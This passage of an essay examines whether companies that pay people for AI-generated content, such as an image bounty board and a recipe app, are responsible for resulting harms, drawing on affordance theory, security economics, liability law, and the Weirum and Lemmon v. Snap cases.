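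After a complaint, the company tries to discourage violations by adding a line above the submit button that reads "Please respect the rights of others." By Davis and Chouinard's definition, though, discouragement involves a barrier that takes effort to get past, and a member can ignore a line of text with almost no effort. Davis and Chouinard give the example of a sign warning that a fence is electric, which works as a demand until a passer-by notices cows safely touching the wire. Members of the board can similarly see that the company's request isn't enforced, because last week's banned images are still on display beside the names of the members who earned money from them.

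The conditions determine whom the offers influence. The ranking handles perception by showing people the offers. The image model supplies much of the dexterity, since someone who could never have retouched a photograph convincingly can now type a sentence instead. Payment through the company's own system lends the work some legitimacy by making it look like ordinary freelancing. Even so, a professional illustrator may see every offer and not be tempted, because clients would drop an illustrator who took one. A twenty-year-old who is behind on rent and whose friends trade such pictures has much more reason to accept.

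Davis later applied the framework to machine learning. In *‘Affordances’ for Machine Learning*, a talk to researchers in the field, Davis (2022) defined affordances as how a technology's features "shape, but do not determine" its uses and effects, and went through a case twice, first to analyze a system and then to imagine remaking it. A paper with the same title, Davis (2023), aims to close the gap between the principles that AI developers profess and what they build. The image board has a small version of this gap, because its rules ban what its form, prices and ranking help to bring about. To remake the board, the company could drop the field for a person's name, stop sorting by price, hold payment until somebody has looked at the picture, or use a model that rejects prompts about real people. Some members would get round the model, so it would only discourage them, but that is still very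 different from putting a request at the top of the page.

AI also makes the first analysis less reliable. In its summary of Davis's book, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that people can use and interpret one AI system in many ways, and that its changing outputs affect their behavior unpredictably. A designer who classifies each feature before launch will get some of them wrong. The company has less excuse for these mistakes after launch, when it can read people's requests.

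### Whether the board itself can be bad

Many engineers would say that the board is only a tool. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky that technology is basically neutral, like a hammer, which can be used to build a house or to torture someone. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given this view its most explicit defense. Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, argued that if objects contained values in any meaningful sense, an observer could find them there, and that nobody can. Pitt's test case was a set of low bridges on Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner had claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep buses, and with them many Black New Yorkers, away from the beaches, though other scholars dispute this. Pitt invited readers to point to the value in a drawing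 of such a bridge. The drawing gives the bridge's height, among many other numbers, but nobody could point to racism in it. A screenshot of the image board would likewise show a form, some dollar signs and a sorted list, but no value that anyone could point to.

Heyndels replies that Pitt describes a bridge as if it were a natural object like a rock. People make artifacts to do something, so a description that leaves out their function is incomplete, and historians and social scientists often find out what those functions are. Functions can also change. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but if killing helps to explain why people went on making it, then killing is one of its functions. The image company may have built its board for dragons, but if its tenth of the banned trade now pays for the servers, that trade is part of the reason the board still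 exists. An auditor could check whether the company's share is paying for the servers.

Boaz Miller, another of Pitt's critics, proposes a stricter test. An artifact embodies a value if some value-laden function requires a certain feature and nothing else reasonably justifies having it. Most of the image board's features have another reasonable justification. Someone may upload reference photographs to get a portrait of a late grandfather, and makers have an honest reason to want the best-paid work at the top. A button marked "undress" would have no such justification. Miller's test therefore detects crude designs but misses a board whose features are each defensible and cause harm in combination.

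Michael Klenk's account, which Tollon (2021) extends in *Artifacts and affordances*, leaves out the designer's intentions because nobody can observe them directly and they stay fixed while people put old objects to new uses. Klenk judges an artifact good or bad by whether we have reason to welcome or oppose the acts it makes possible. Since almost any object makes almost any act possible, he adds a matter of degree, which depends on how many people could do the act with the object, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how ordinary the circumstances are. A murderer could use a spoon with extreme persistence, but an assault rifle makes killing easy. On the image board, thousands of members could make the banned picture in minutes on any weekday. On Klenk's account, that would count against the board even if the company sincerely intended it for pictures of dragons.

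Tollon thinks Klenk needs to say more about the people involved. A glass of water affords drinking to everyone, but only a thirsty person feels drawn to it, so Tollon separates affordances that connect with somebody's concerns from those that are merely there. Tollon also grades affordances by force, from inviting to demanding, and links force to "nudges", which play on predictable habits of thought. When British employers began enrolling workers in pensions unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%, according to a study Tollon cites. Nudges can work without changing anyone's economic incentives. A bounty board changes both layout and incentives, so there is reason to expect a stronger effect, though the pension figure doesn't show how much stronger. Tollon concludes that design alone does not fix an artifact's values, because they also depend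 on how people perceive it.

Another challenge to neutrality does not depend on bad users. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) assess David Morrow's dispute with Pitt in *The Ethics of Technology*. Morrow takes neutrality to mean that a technology does harm on balance only if its users have condemnable preferences. He answers that a technology can also create collective action problems, in which people with ordinary preferences make things worse for everyone. This could happen with the cooking app if four thousand well-meaning people each sent in one harmless recipe and overwhelmed the editor who was supposed to catch the dangerous ones. The faked newsreader is a different case, since the person who makes the fake has done something condemnable.

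This dispute matters less to the question of blame than the slogans about guns suggest. *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial* (Iba, 2014) defends neutrality and directs the criticism at what humans do, which includes choosing to sort a page by price. An essay published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, observes that there has always been some human to share the praise or blame for a technology's effects. Pitt worries that people will excuse themselves by blaming their machines, and Miller retorts that arms makers use neutrality to excuse themselves. Both worries are reasonable, and neither is an argument against blaming the company that runs the board. Someone who agrees with Pitt can fault its managers for their choices, while someone who follows Klenk and concludes that the board is bad still has to show that anybody is at fault for it.

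### From encouraging an act to answering for it

The fact that a design encourages a behavior does not by itself mean the designer is to blame for it. In one of Davis and Chouinard's examples, teenagers recognize stairs, curbs and steep hills as good places for skateboarding tricks. In the framework's terms, they encourage skateboarding, even though the stairs and curbs were built for pedestrians. Yet few people would blame the architect if a skateboarder broke a wrist on the stairs.

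The image company differs from the architect mainly in what it knows and what it can still change. The architect finished the stairs and left, while the company handles every payment and could reorder the page at any time. Its share of the money gives it a reason not to look at what is happening, but not looking would not excuse it. Heyndels argues that ignorance can be culpable, and that people who create new technologies for wide use have a heavy responsibility to assess the harm they might do.

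None of these considerations comes from affordance theory, and critics are right that the theory by itself doesn't assign fault. Pan (2026), in *Affordances Theory*, fairly classifies it as a theory for design and action. A traffic engineer can likewise show that a junction produces crashes without deciding whether the council was negligent. The engineer's finding still matters to that decision, because the council can no longer blame every crash on bad drivers. An affordance analysis of the image board is useful in the same way, and it also identifies which of the company's choices to examine.

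A more damaging objection is that affordances depend on the user. If the same page tempts the twenty-year-old but does not tempt the illustrator, the difference seems to lie in them. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) defines an affordance as a relation among an actor *a*, an object *o* and an environment *e*, each with its own properties. For example, the relation "can lift" does not hold among a frail man, an oak armchair and a living room, but it might if any one of the three were replaced. Members of the image board bring their own skills and debts, but the company provides the object and much of the environment, so its choices affect what the page affords every member who visits.

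Foreseeing the outcome also does not require knowing which member will accept. Suppose one visitor in a thousand would make the banned image for fifty dollars, and visitors decide independently. If 5,000 of them see the request, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. If a sterner warning deterred four out of five of the willing visitors, the chance would still be about 63%, because a bounty needs only one taker. The bounty's pull varies from person to person, which is a good reason not to blame the page for a particular member's decision, but that variation does not make the outcome hard to foresee.

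Defenders of the user's responsibility can also say that every reward encourages something. A salary encourages people to come to work, and it encourages some of them to pad their timesheets. Davis and Chouinard's definition helps here because it is comparative. A design encourages an act when it favors that act over the alternatives. In the cooking app, a contributor who spends four hours testing and photographing a recipe earns fifty cents an hour, while one who has the assistant write fifty untested recipes in an hour earns a hundred dollars. Because the company pays the same for both kinds of recipe, the careless contributor earns two hundred times as much per hour. If it paid only after a tester had cooked the dish, most of that advantage would disappear. However, nearly every scheme pays a little better for cutting corners, and affordance theorists have no figure above which that becomes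 a fault.

Affordance theory does not require that blaming the company reduce the maker's blame, though some people resist blaming the company because they assume it would. The maker is responsible for making the image, the requester for commissioning it, and the company for a page that showed the commission to thousands of people and then paid out on it. The maker would be no guiltier if they had produced the same image without the company's involvement. Credit works the same way. A company whose offer leads people to test and share good recipes deserves some of the thanks, and the cooks deserve no less for it. Compensation is harder to divide because the newsreader's losses come to a fixed sum, and the six mechanisms don't help decide who should pay how much of it.

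## The case from security economics

Economists who study security start by asking who should bear losses like the newsreader's, because the answer affects how many other people suffer the same harm next year. They may therefore hold that a company should bear the losses even if it meant no harm, simply because it could have prevented them cheaply. This argument grew out of a dispute about cash machines.

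### Who paid when a cash machine went wrong

In the early 1990s Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, advised in a series of court cases about "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine debits that customers insisted they had not made. His paper *Liability and Computer Security* contrasts how two countries handled them. An American judge had ruled in *Judd v. Citibank* that a bank could not treat its own computers as infallible, because customers could never prove otherwise. After that, American banks had to refund a disputed electronic debit within thirty days unless they could prove that the claim was an attempted fraud. British banks told complainants that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. When one policeman came home from holiday and complained that his account was empty, his bank prompted his prosecution for attempted deception. The court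 convicted him, though he later won his appeal. The bank had 150 to 200 other disputed transactions on its books and had investigated none of them.

Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* reports that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong, became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks, which had to pay for fraud themselves, suffered much less, even though they spent less on security. British banks bought special hardware to manage customers' PINs, while most American banks made do with software. Anderson concluded that the British banks wanted the hardware mainly so they could point to it when disputing customers' claims.

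Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls still puzzling over this in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that the cause was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review in *Science*, explain that British bank staff got lazy because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

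The evidence compares banks in a few countries, which differed in other ways too, and the explanation came years after the data. Still, it counts against the view that liability works only by making companies spend more, because liability also gave American banks a reason to care whether their spending worked.

Anderson and Moore conclude from such cases that systems are especially likely to fail when "the person guarding them is not the person who suffers when they fail". Computer viruses are another example. According to Anderson's 2001 paper, Varian had noticed that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computer from a virus but would hardly spend a dollar to stop it from being used to attack Amazon. Varian wanted network operators to pay for the attacks their networks carried, because the operators could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves.

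Reward schemes differ in how much of the harm from a failure falls on the operator. When invalid reports flooded Google's open-source bug bounty, the work of reading them fell on Google, which suspended the program without a lawsuit. Anderson's *The Threat* describes the opposite arrangement, in which Alice guards a system and Bob bears the loss when it fails. On the image board, the company is Alice and the newsreader is Bob, and the company also keeps a tenth of the fee. The cooking app falls in between, since a poisoned reader will probably stop using it and tell other people why, which harms the company, though far less than the reader.

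Opening a scheme to more people can help or hurt, depending on what it needs from its participants. Anderson and Moore describe a model of Varian's in which a system's reliability may depend on everyone's combined effort or on the effort of the least careful person. Adding people makes the system more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. Bug hunting depends mostly on combined effort, so a bounty benefits from each additional participant. The safety of canning instructions, however, depends on the least careful contributor whose work gets through.

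### The cheapest cost avoider

Anderson and Moore borrowed from lawyers, who had long argued that liability should go to the party best able to manage the risk. Much of that argument goes back to the American law professor Guido Calabresi's 1970 book, *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book on tort theory in fifty years and links it with the phrase "cheapest cost avoider".

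Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argue that efficiency calls for minimizing the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. If nobody is sure whether an activity is worth the harm it does, the cost of the harm should fall on the party best placed to compare the activity's benefits with that harm. For accidents and pollution, this suggests the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily bargain with the cheapest avoider and induce them to act.

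Those who hold the user responsible have a good reply to this. Holding back an untested recipe costs the user nothing, while any precaution the company could take would cost something, so the user appears to be the cheapest cost avoider after all.

Charging people changes their behavior only if the charge reaches them, which is why the last of Calabresi and Melamed's steps matters here. An injured reader cannot bargain with an anonymous contributor before or after the harm. The company already deals with every contributor, writes the terms and sends the money, so it can induce care just by changing what it pays for.

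Calabresi and Melamed considered the distribution of wealth and "other justice reasons" as well as efficiency, though they admitted that these justice reasons were hard to define. Some such limit on efficiency is necessary. A newsreader could avoid many fakes by never appearing on camera, and in some cases that might be the cheapest precaution, but hardly anyone would conclude that the newsreader should bear the loss.

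### Wrongdoers with no money and no name

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell examines why liability may not adequately deter people who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because nobody can collect the other $70,000. In Shavell's model, people choose the amount of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the payment they expect to make. If they could pay in full, they would weigh the whole harm and take the right amount of care. People with less take less care, and under strict liability those with very little take none.

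For example, a $3,000 precaution that removes a 5% chance of that $100,000 accident prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But the person with only $30,000 to lose expects to save just $1,500, and so doesn't take it. A contributor who sends fifty untested recipes to earn a hundred dollars may have no savings to lose.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) also considers the chance that a wrongdoer never faces a suit. This compounds the problem of wrongdoers who can't pay for all the harm they cause. If victims identify one wrongdoer in ten, and that wrongdoer owns $30,000, the expected payment for $100,000 of harm is $3,000. The share identified may be even lower in a scheme that requires only an email address.

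One remedy in the 1986 paper is to extend liability to somebody connected with the wrongdoer, as the law does when it makes employers answer for their employees. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the degree that the other party has money at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does. Most companies that run reward schemes have more money than the participants. They have less control than an employer, since they cannot supervise strangers or threaten to fire them, but they decide what earns a reward.

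Prison is another remedy, since it can deter people with no assets, although Shavell notes that it is expensive for society. Anderson came to favor it for some crimes. According to his 2012 paper, the people who ran the Rustock network of hijacked computers, which sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010, made roughly $3.5 million from it, while the world spent about $1 billion fighting spam. Because a small number of gangs committed many of these crimes, he thought governments should spend more on arresting them. So security economists do not always want the operator to pay. Where a few gangs do most of the damage, the police may be the cheapest cost avoider. Arrests help less against thousands of people who each use a chatbot to make a few hundred dollars.

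### How much care is enough

Still, an operator need not prevent every harm it could. The usual way to express this limit comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and several other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines badly, the whole row drifted away, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the man in charge of her had gone ashore the evening before and had not returned.

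The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have had somebody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand ruled only that, in a crowded wartime harbor during daylight working hours, the owner should have had a man aboard unless the man had some excuse for being away.

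The barge's owner had not touched the lines, but Hand still expected it to allow for other people's mistakes, since with so much "haste and bustle" somebody was likely to do the work badly. The court divided the loss from the sinking equally among the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug.

Lawyers now apply the rule well beyond harbor accidents. To take invented figures for the cooking app, if one untested canning recipe in ten thousand gives a reader botulism, at a cost of $500,000, the expected harm is $50 per recipe. If a cook can test a batch for $40, the company should either pay for the test or stop buying canning recipes. A salad recipe might be a thousand times less dangerous, so its expected harm would be five cents and a $40 test would waste money. The rule is only as good as the estimates used, and a company has no estimates if it has never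 looked into how often its recipes make people ill.

### When abuse pays

An operator also has to work out which precautions would change anyone's behavior. The sender of a bogus entry pays the cost of producing it, c, whether or not it succeeds. With probability p the entry gets through and earns the reward, R. With probability q somebody catches and punishes the sender, at a cost to the sender of F. The expected gain is pR − c − qF, so abuse pays when

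pR > c + qF

Curl's bug bounty paid about $1,150 on average. If one bogus report in two hundred earns that reward and nobody punishes the rest, a bogus report is worth an average of $5.75 before costs. A sender gains $5.65 on each report if an AI system can write it for ten cents, but loses $54.25 if it takes $60 worth of a person's time. The success rate and costs are assumptions, but the result doesn't depend on their exact values. A sender who spends ten cents per report breaks even with a one-in-11,500 chance of success, while one who spends $60 needs better than a one-in-twenty chance, which mostly requires knowing something about security.

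Better checking alone may not reverse this. If reviewers let through only a tenth as many bogus reports, the sender would still make an average of almost fifty cents per report sent. If one bogus report in a hundred led to a penalty, that penalty would have to exceed $565 to make sending them unprofitable, and closing a free account costs its owner almost nothing. Reviewers read two hundred reports for every one that gets through. At ten minutes per report, they spend about 33 hours on those two hundred, while the sender spends $20.

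The calculation shows when abuse is profitable, but it does not predict how many people will take the opportunity. It leaves out, among others, people who send reports for fun or for the credit and people who sincerely believe what a chatbot told them.

The operator can change those conditions. It sets R, influences p through its terms and checks, and can raise c or q, for instance by asking for a deposit. The sender decides only whether to take part. Terms that were sensible when an entry cost $60 can also be badly wrong when an entry costs ten cents, even if the company hasn't changed them. As with the image board, the company has less of an excuse once it can see what people are sending.

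### Platforms and the people outside them

Kathryn Spier, an economist at Harvard Law School, and Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, have applied this tradition to online platforms. Courts and legislators have justified protections such as Section 230 partly on the economic grounds that liability would stifle innovation and that platforms already had enough commercial reason to police wrongdoers. In *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), Spier and Van Loo argue that this reasoning was unsound and that Congress legislated in 1996 before economists had done the relevant work.

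They give four main reasons. Many harms fall on people outside the platform. Many wrongdoers cannot pay. Platforms make money from engagement, including engagement with harmful material. And platforms can now prevent much harm through automated monitoring. Earlier modeling by Spier and a co-author is relevant to the first reason, since a platform has no financial incentive to avoid harming people who are not its customers.

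All four apply to the image board. The newsreader may never have visited it, the makers are strangers with little money, the company takes a share of each payment, and software could screen requests that name a real person. The case against the cooking company is weaker on the first point, because the people its recipes might poison are its own readers. It has some commercial reason to protect them, though perhaps not enough, since readers cannot tell a tested recipe from an untested one by looking.

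Spier and Van Loo want the law to impose more liability on platforms in many contexts, though they do not propose making platforms pay for everything their users do. They treat the choice between strict liability and negligence as a further question. Their argument concerns platforms in general, but it fits a reward scheme even better, because the scheme's operator pays the abuser.

### Britain changes who pays

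Britain, whose banks had been the bad example, has since moved a large loss from customers to payment firms. In authorised push payment fraud, a swindler persuades someone to send money from their own account, perhaps as a deposit on a flat that does not exist. Because the customer had approved the payment, banks long had no general duty to refund it, though many did so under a voluntary code. On October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator began to require refunds for most victims, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half.

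That split follows Calabresi's logic closely. The receiving firm opened the swindler's account, so it had the best chance to check who the swindler was, but it used to pay very little when it got this wrong.

Victims benefited quickly. The regulator found that in the rule's first three months, firms returned 86% of the money lost in the cases it covered. It is much less clear that fraud fell. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counted fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12% to about £257 million, largely because of investment scams. Cases had also fallen in 2024, when the rule applied only in the last few months.

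One possible reason is that the rule covers only some of the parties who could prevent the fraud. Most of these scams begin online, often with a false advertisement or a message on a social network, and the company that carried it owes nothing under the rule. Banks complain about this, and they have an obvious interest in sharing the cost, but Spier and Van Loo's reasoning supports them. Liability may also take years to change how firms work. It is too early to tell from the figures, and this experiment is weaker support for the theory than the cash machines were.

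### Careless users

If an operator pays whenever something goes wrong, other people may stop being careful. British bankers made this argument in the 1990s, predicting that automatic refunds would set off an avalanche of false claims. But American banks, which already gave such refunds, were losing only about $15,000 each per year to customers who lied, according to Anderson's study of liability, and they used cameras to settle disputes in high-risk cities. That evidence is old and concerns small sums paid to customers the banks knew, so it may not hold for large payments to strangers. Britain's refund rule accounts for the risk of carelessness by letting firms deduct up to £100 from a claim and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable.

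In a reward scheme, readers won't risk botulism just because the company would pay the hospital bill, but contributors might become careless. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a similar problem. A user consults an AI system before doing something risky and can spend resources on checking its answer, while the developer can spend resources on making the system more accurate. Making the developer liable for harm gives it a reason to improve accuracy but gives the user less reason to check. Making the user liable has the opposite effect. In the model, user liability is better only if it gets the user to check and the checking is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough, the developer should be liable.

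The model has no data behind it, and it assumes that users can pay for the harm they do, which Shavell's contributors can't. Those contributors have almost no incentive to check, so making the operator liable will hardly weaken it. A court can also hold both the operator and the contributor liable, as the court in *Carroll Towing* did with three companies.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defense that people know AI makes mistakes and should check for themselves. Schneier, a security expert, objects that this defense would create a bad incentive. If a company is liable for the mistakes of its human writers but not for those of its AI, it has a reason to replace the writers even when the AI is worse.

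### Too much caution

Andreessen Horowitz and the R Street Institute have the opposite worry, that operators would become too careful. An operator that pays for all the harm a scheme does, but collects only part of the benefit, may close a scheme that was worth having. The cooking app's readers, for example, get free recipes, but the company earns very little of what those recipes are worth to them. De Chiara and colleagues found that when the developer is liable, people may also avoid an AI system that would have been useful to them, because they expect that they won't bother to check it and fear for their reputations if it goes wrong.

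Spier and Van Loo take this worry seriously but think judges have given it too much weight. One study they cite, by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on medical devices, found that high liability discouraged some innovation but also made doctors and hospitals want new devices as protection. On average, the second effect was larger. Medical devices are very different from recipe bounties, so the study shows only that liability doesn't inevitably stifle innovation.

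Under a negligence rule, an operator that takes due care owes nothing, however much harm its users do, so it has no reason to take more care than the Hand rule requires. But this protection depends on how well the operator can predict what a court will call due care. No court has yet said how many recipes one editor can responsibly review, and a company unsure of the standard might cancel its rewards to be safe.

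### Operators who cannot pay either

Shavell's argument about poor wrongdoers also applies to poor operators. A start-up with $30,000 in the bank has the same reason as any contributor to ignore a $100,000 risk. Making it liable will not give it enough reason to be careful and may not compensate the victim.

One answer is to require operators to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell's 1986 paper describes a drawback of such rules. A chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss is about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would shut out an owner who was willing to pay the $100,000 and would have been tolerably careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both requirements have this drawback, although either may also improve decisions about risk. Volunteer-run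 open-source projects would be among the first shut out.

Insurance works better when the insurer can see how careful the customer is and set the price accordingly. If it cannot, compulsory cover may make the customer more careless. An insurer covering a reward scheme could read the published terms and ask for a cap on entries per person, but it would have trouble telling how closely an editor reads the entries. Insurers also dislike risks that strike all their customers at once. Anderson and Moore thought this was one reason few companies could buy insurance against cyberattacks, and they doubted that even Microsoft could get cover if the law made software companies liable for flaws in their products. Reward schemes could carry the same kind of risk, because a new AI model that floods one bounty with entries could flood hundreds of others in the same week.

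Britain ran into the small-operator problem as well. The Payment Systems Regulator had planned to require refunds of up to £415,000, but it cut the limit to £85,000 shortly before the rule began, after payment firms warned about the effect of a few very large claims. The lower limit still covered nearly all cases. Such a limit keeps small firms in business by leaving victims to bear any losses above it.

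Shavell (1983) argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both regulation and liability is generally better than relying on either one. A regulator knows too little about each risk to set exactly the right precautions, and liability is too weak when the people responsible cannot pay or never face a suit. For a small reward scheme, combining them might mean a few simple mandatory rules, such as a limit on entries per person, and liability for operators who should have done more and can afford to pay.

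## How courts have treated rewards that led people to cause harm

Under Shavell's combined approach, courts would still have to decide, after someone was hurt, which operators should have done more. In the closest cases so far, a company gave young people a reason to drive fast, and the victims' families wanted the company held responsible for the crash along with the driver.

### A cash prize for finding a disc jockey

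In the summer of 1970 the radio station KHJ had 48% of the teenage audience in Los Angeles, and its nearest rival had 13%. To attract more listeners and advertising money, KHJ spent about $40,000 on a month of promotions. On July 16 it ran a contest in which a disc jockey known as The Real Don Steele drove around the area in a conspicuous red car while the station announced where he was heading. The first person to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash and a short interview on the air. The station offered twenty-five dollars in one announcement and warned listeners in another to "get your kids out of the street".

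Robert Sentner, 17, and Marsha Baime, 19, drove separately to a theater where Steele had stopped, but somebody had already won there. Each then followed Steele's car toward the next stop. For several miles they jockeyed for the place closest behind him, at up to 80 miles an hour, while the station announced that he was taking more money to Thousand Oaks. When Steele left the freeway, one of the two forced another car onto the center divider, where it overturned, killing its driver. Baime stopped to report the accident. Sentner paused to tell a passing officer, then caught up with Steele and collected a prize.

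The dead man's wife and children sued. Sentner settled for the limit of his insurance, and a jury returned a $300,000 verdict against Baime and the station. The station appealed, and in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the verdict. Justice Mosk rejected each of the station's arguments in an opinion reprinted in H2O's *Intro to US Legal system week 9*.

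The station argued that nobody could have foreseen the death. Mosk treated foreseeability as a question for the jury and looked only for evidence that could support its answer, and he found plenty. Teenagers were out of school and bored, and whoever got there fastest would win money and a moment of fame. Steele testified that he had previously noticed cars following him from stop to stop.

The station argued in its defense that no earlier contest had injured anyone. Mosk replied that this argument "confuses foreseeability with hindsight". If a scheme's danger became foreseeable only after it had hurt someone, its first victim could never recover damages.

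The station also argued that it could assume other people would drive carefully. Mosk accepted that assumption only for carelessness that a person has no reason to expect. Reckless driving by contestants was the danger that made the contest unreasonable, so it could not excuse the station. The modern Restatement applies the same reasoning to a train engineer who neglects to sound the horn.

KHJ also relied on the rule that people ordinarily have no duty to control what others do. Mosk held that the rule protects those who fail to help, and that it did not cover KHJ, which had created the risk. He cited a 1925 Utah case in which an ice cream company's employees threw candy from a parade float, causing children to run for it and injure a spectator. An operator that pays people for entries will similarly find it hard to claim that it was only a bystander. Wanting no one hurt does not help the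 operator much either. Intent mattered in *Grokster* and *Cox* because the plaintiffs there wanted to hold a business liable for its customers' wrong, whereas the Weirum family accused the station itself of carelessness.

Almost every activity carries some danger, so Mosk weighed the contest's danger against its usefulness. A high-speed chase can kill, and he did not think entertainment or advertising revenue could justify that risk, especially since KHJ could have entertained its listeners with a contest that kept them off the roads. He did not name an alternative, but a telephone quiz would have worked.

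Finally, the station warned that stores would now be liable for customers who hurried to a "while-they-last" sale, and sports teams for fans who rushed to buy the last tickets. Mosk replied that haste in those cases is an unavoidable side effect of limited supply, whereas KHJ had created a race on public streets and used live broadcasts to make it more exciting.

The cooking company could argue that its two-dollar offer is more like the sale, since it pays for every recipe it publishes and nobody has to come first. A poisoned reader's lawyer would answer that contributors hurry because the company pays by the recipe and hardly checks, both of which it could change, and not because of anything about cooking. I think the lawyer's argument is stronger, but Mosk's distinction doesn't settle the question, because the company never urged anyone to be quick.

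*Weirum* applies less well to the image board. A paid request there has one winner, as the contest did, but the drivers, Sentner and Baime, were only careless, while someone who fakes a sexual picture of a newsreader does it on purpose. Mosk's rule covered a third person's "innocent or negligent" reaction, and he had no reason to go further in that case. *Weirum* also involved a death, and courts are generally slower to compensate people for humiliation or lost income than for physical injury.

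### Trophies with a secret condition

KHJ announced its prize to the whole city, but Snap, the company behind the photo-sharing app Snapchat, rewarded users with trophies and other recognition without explaining how to earn them. The app also had a "speed filter" that printed the phone's speed on a picture. Many users suspected that a picture showing 100 miles an hour would earn a reward.

On May 28, 2017, 17-year-old Jason Davis was driving his friends Landen Brown, 20, and Hunter Morby, 17, through Walworth County, Wisconsin, at speeds of up to 123 miles an hour. Brown, in the front passenger seat, opened Snapchat's speed filter. Minutes later the car ran off the road at about 113 miles an hour, hit a tree and burst into flames, killing all three. Brown's and Morby's parents sued Snap for negligent design. They alleged that Snap knew or should have known what its users believed because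 of news articles, an online petition, at least three accidents and another lawsuit, and that its warnings had not worked.

A federal judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it. Wardlaw (2021), in *Lemmon v. Snap*, wrote that the parents' claim neither treated Snap as a publisher nor relied on information from somebody else. The parents objected to a defect in the product, "the interplay between Snapchat's reward system and the Speed Filter", both of which Snap had built, and not to Brown's picture. Snap could have made the app safer without changing anything its users wrote or posted. In a footnote, Wardlaw added that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the boys other people's pictures of speeding, because that would hold Snap liable for publishing them.

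The Ninth Circuit left open whether the app had caused the crash. On March 31, 2022, the trial judge ruled that the parents had adequately alleged that it did. In reasoning quoted in Goldman's *Does Snapchat's Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?*, the judge said that people looking for an unknown trophy connected with the filter would plausibly go faster to find it, since the filter recorded only speed. The judge thought that the filter encouraged speeding even without trophies, and found it "highly implausible" that people would use it mainly for walks, train journeys and Ferris wheels.

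This counts against an operator that hopes to avoid liability by keeping its conditions vague. If people can change only one thing to win a reward, they will change it, even if no one asks them to.

Snap removed the filter in June 2021, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, cited in ABA Journal's *Snapchat may be liable for speed filter used by teen before crash*. The parents' suit was still pending in January 2023, when Bloomberg Law's *Snap Must Face Lawsuit Blaming Speed Filter for Crash Injuries* (2023) mentioned it. Both rulings assumed the parents' allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, so neither is a finding that the boys sped up for a trophy.

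Eric Goldman, the law professor who welcomed *Taamneh*, criticizes the Ninth Circuit's decision in an article titled *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*. Goldman argues that the filter's only purpose was to make pictures for people to share, so a claim about the filter is really a claim about content. Goldman suggests that similar suits could follow against other services. If YouTube created a category for videos of people exploring abandoned buildings, a property owner might sue it for encouraging trespass. A TikTok user who injured a bystander while filming a stunt might blame TikTok because stunts attract views, even if the video never went online. Goldman also thinks that a suit bound to fail should fail early, before it costs everyone money, and expected this one to fail because a Georgia court had found that Snap owed no duty in a similar case. Georgia's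 supreme court later reversed that ruling.

Techdirt's *Why The Ninth Circuit's Decision In Lemmon V. Snap Is Wrong* defends Snap on the facts as well as the law. It argues that Snap never told anyone to speed and warned people not to use the app while driving. It also argues that speed isn't always dangerous, since an airline passenger can safely record a very high speed, while a cyclist can be in danger at a much lower one. It concedes that the parents might have had a legitimate claim if Snap had announced "Drive 100 mph and win a prize!", because Section 230 doesn't cover a platform's own harmful speech.

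That concession matters more for open rewards than it did for Snap because most operators publish their conditions, and the published offer is the operator's own speech. But the cooking company requests new recipes with a photograph in its offer and does not promote untested ones there, so the concession would not decide the case against it.

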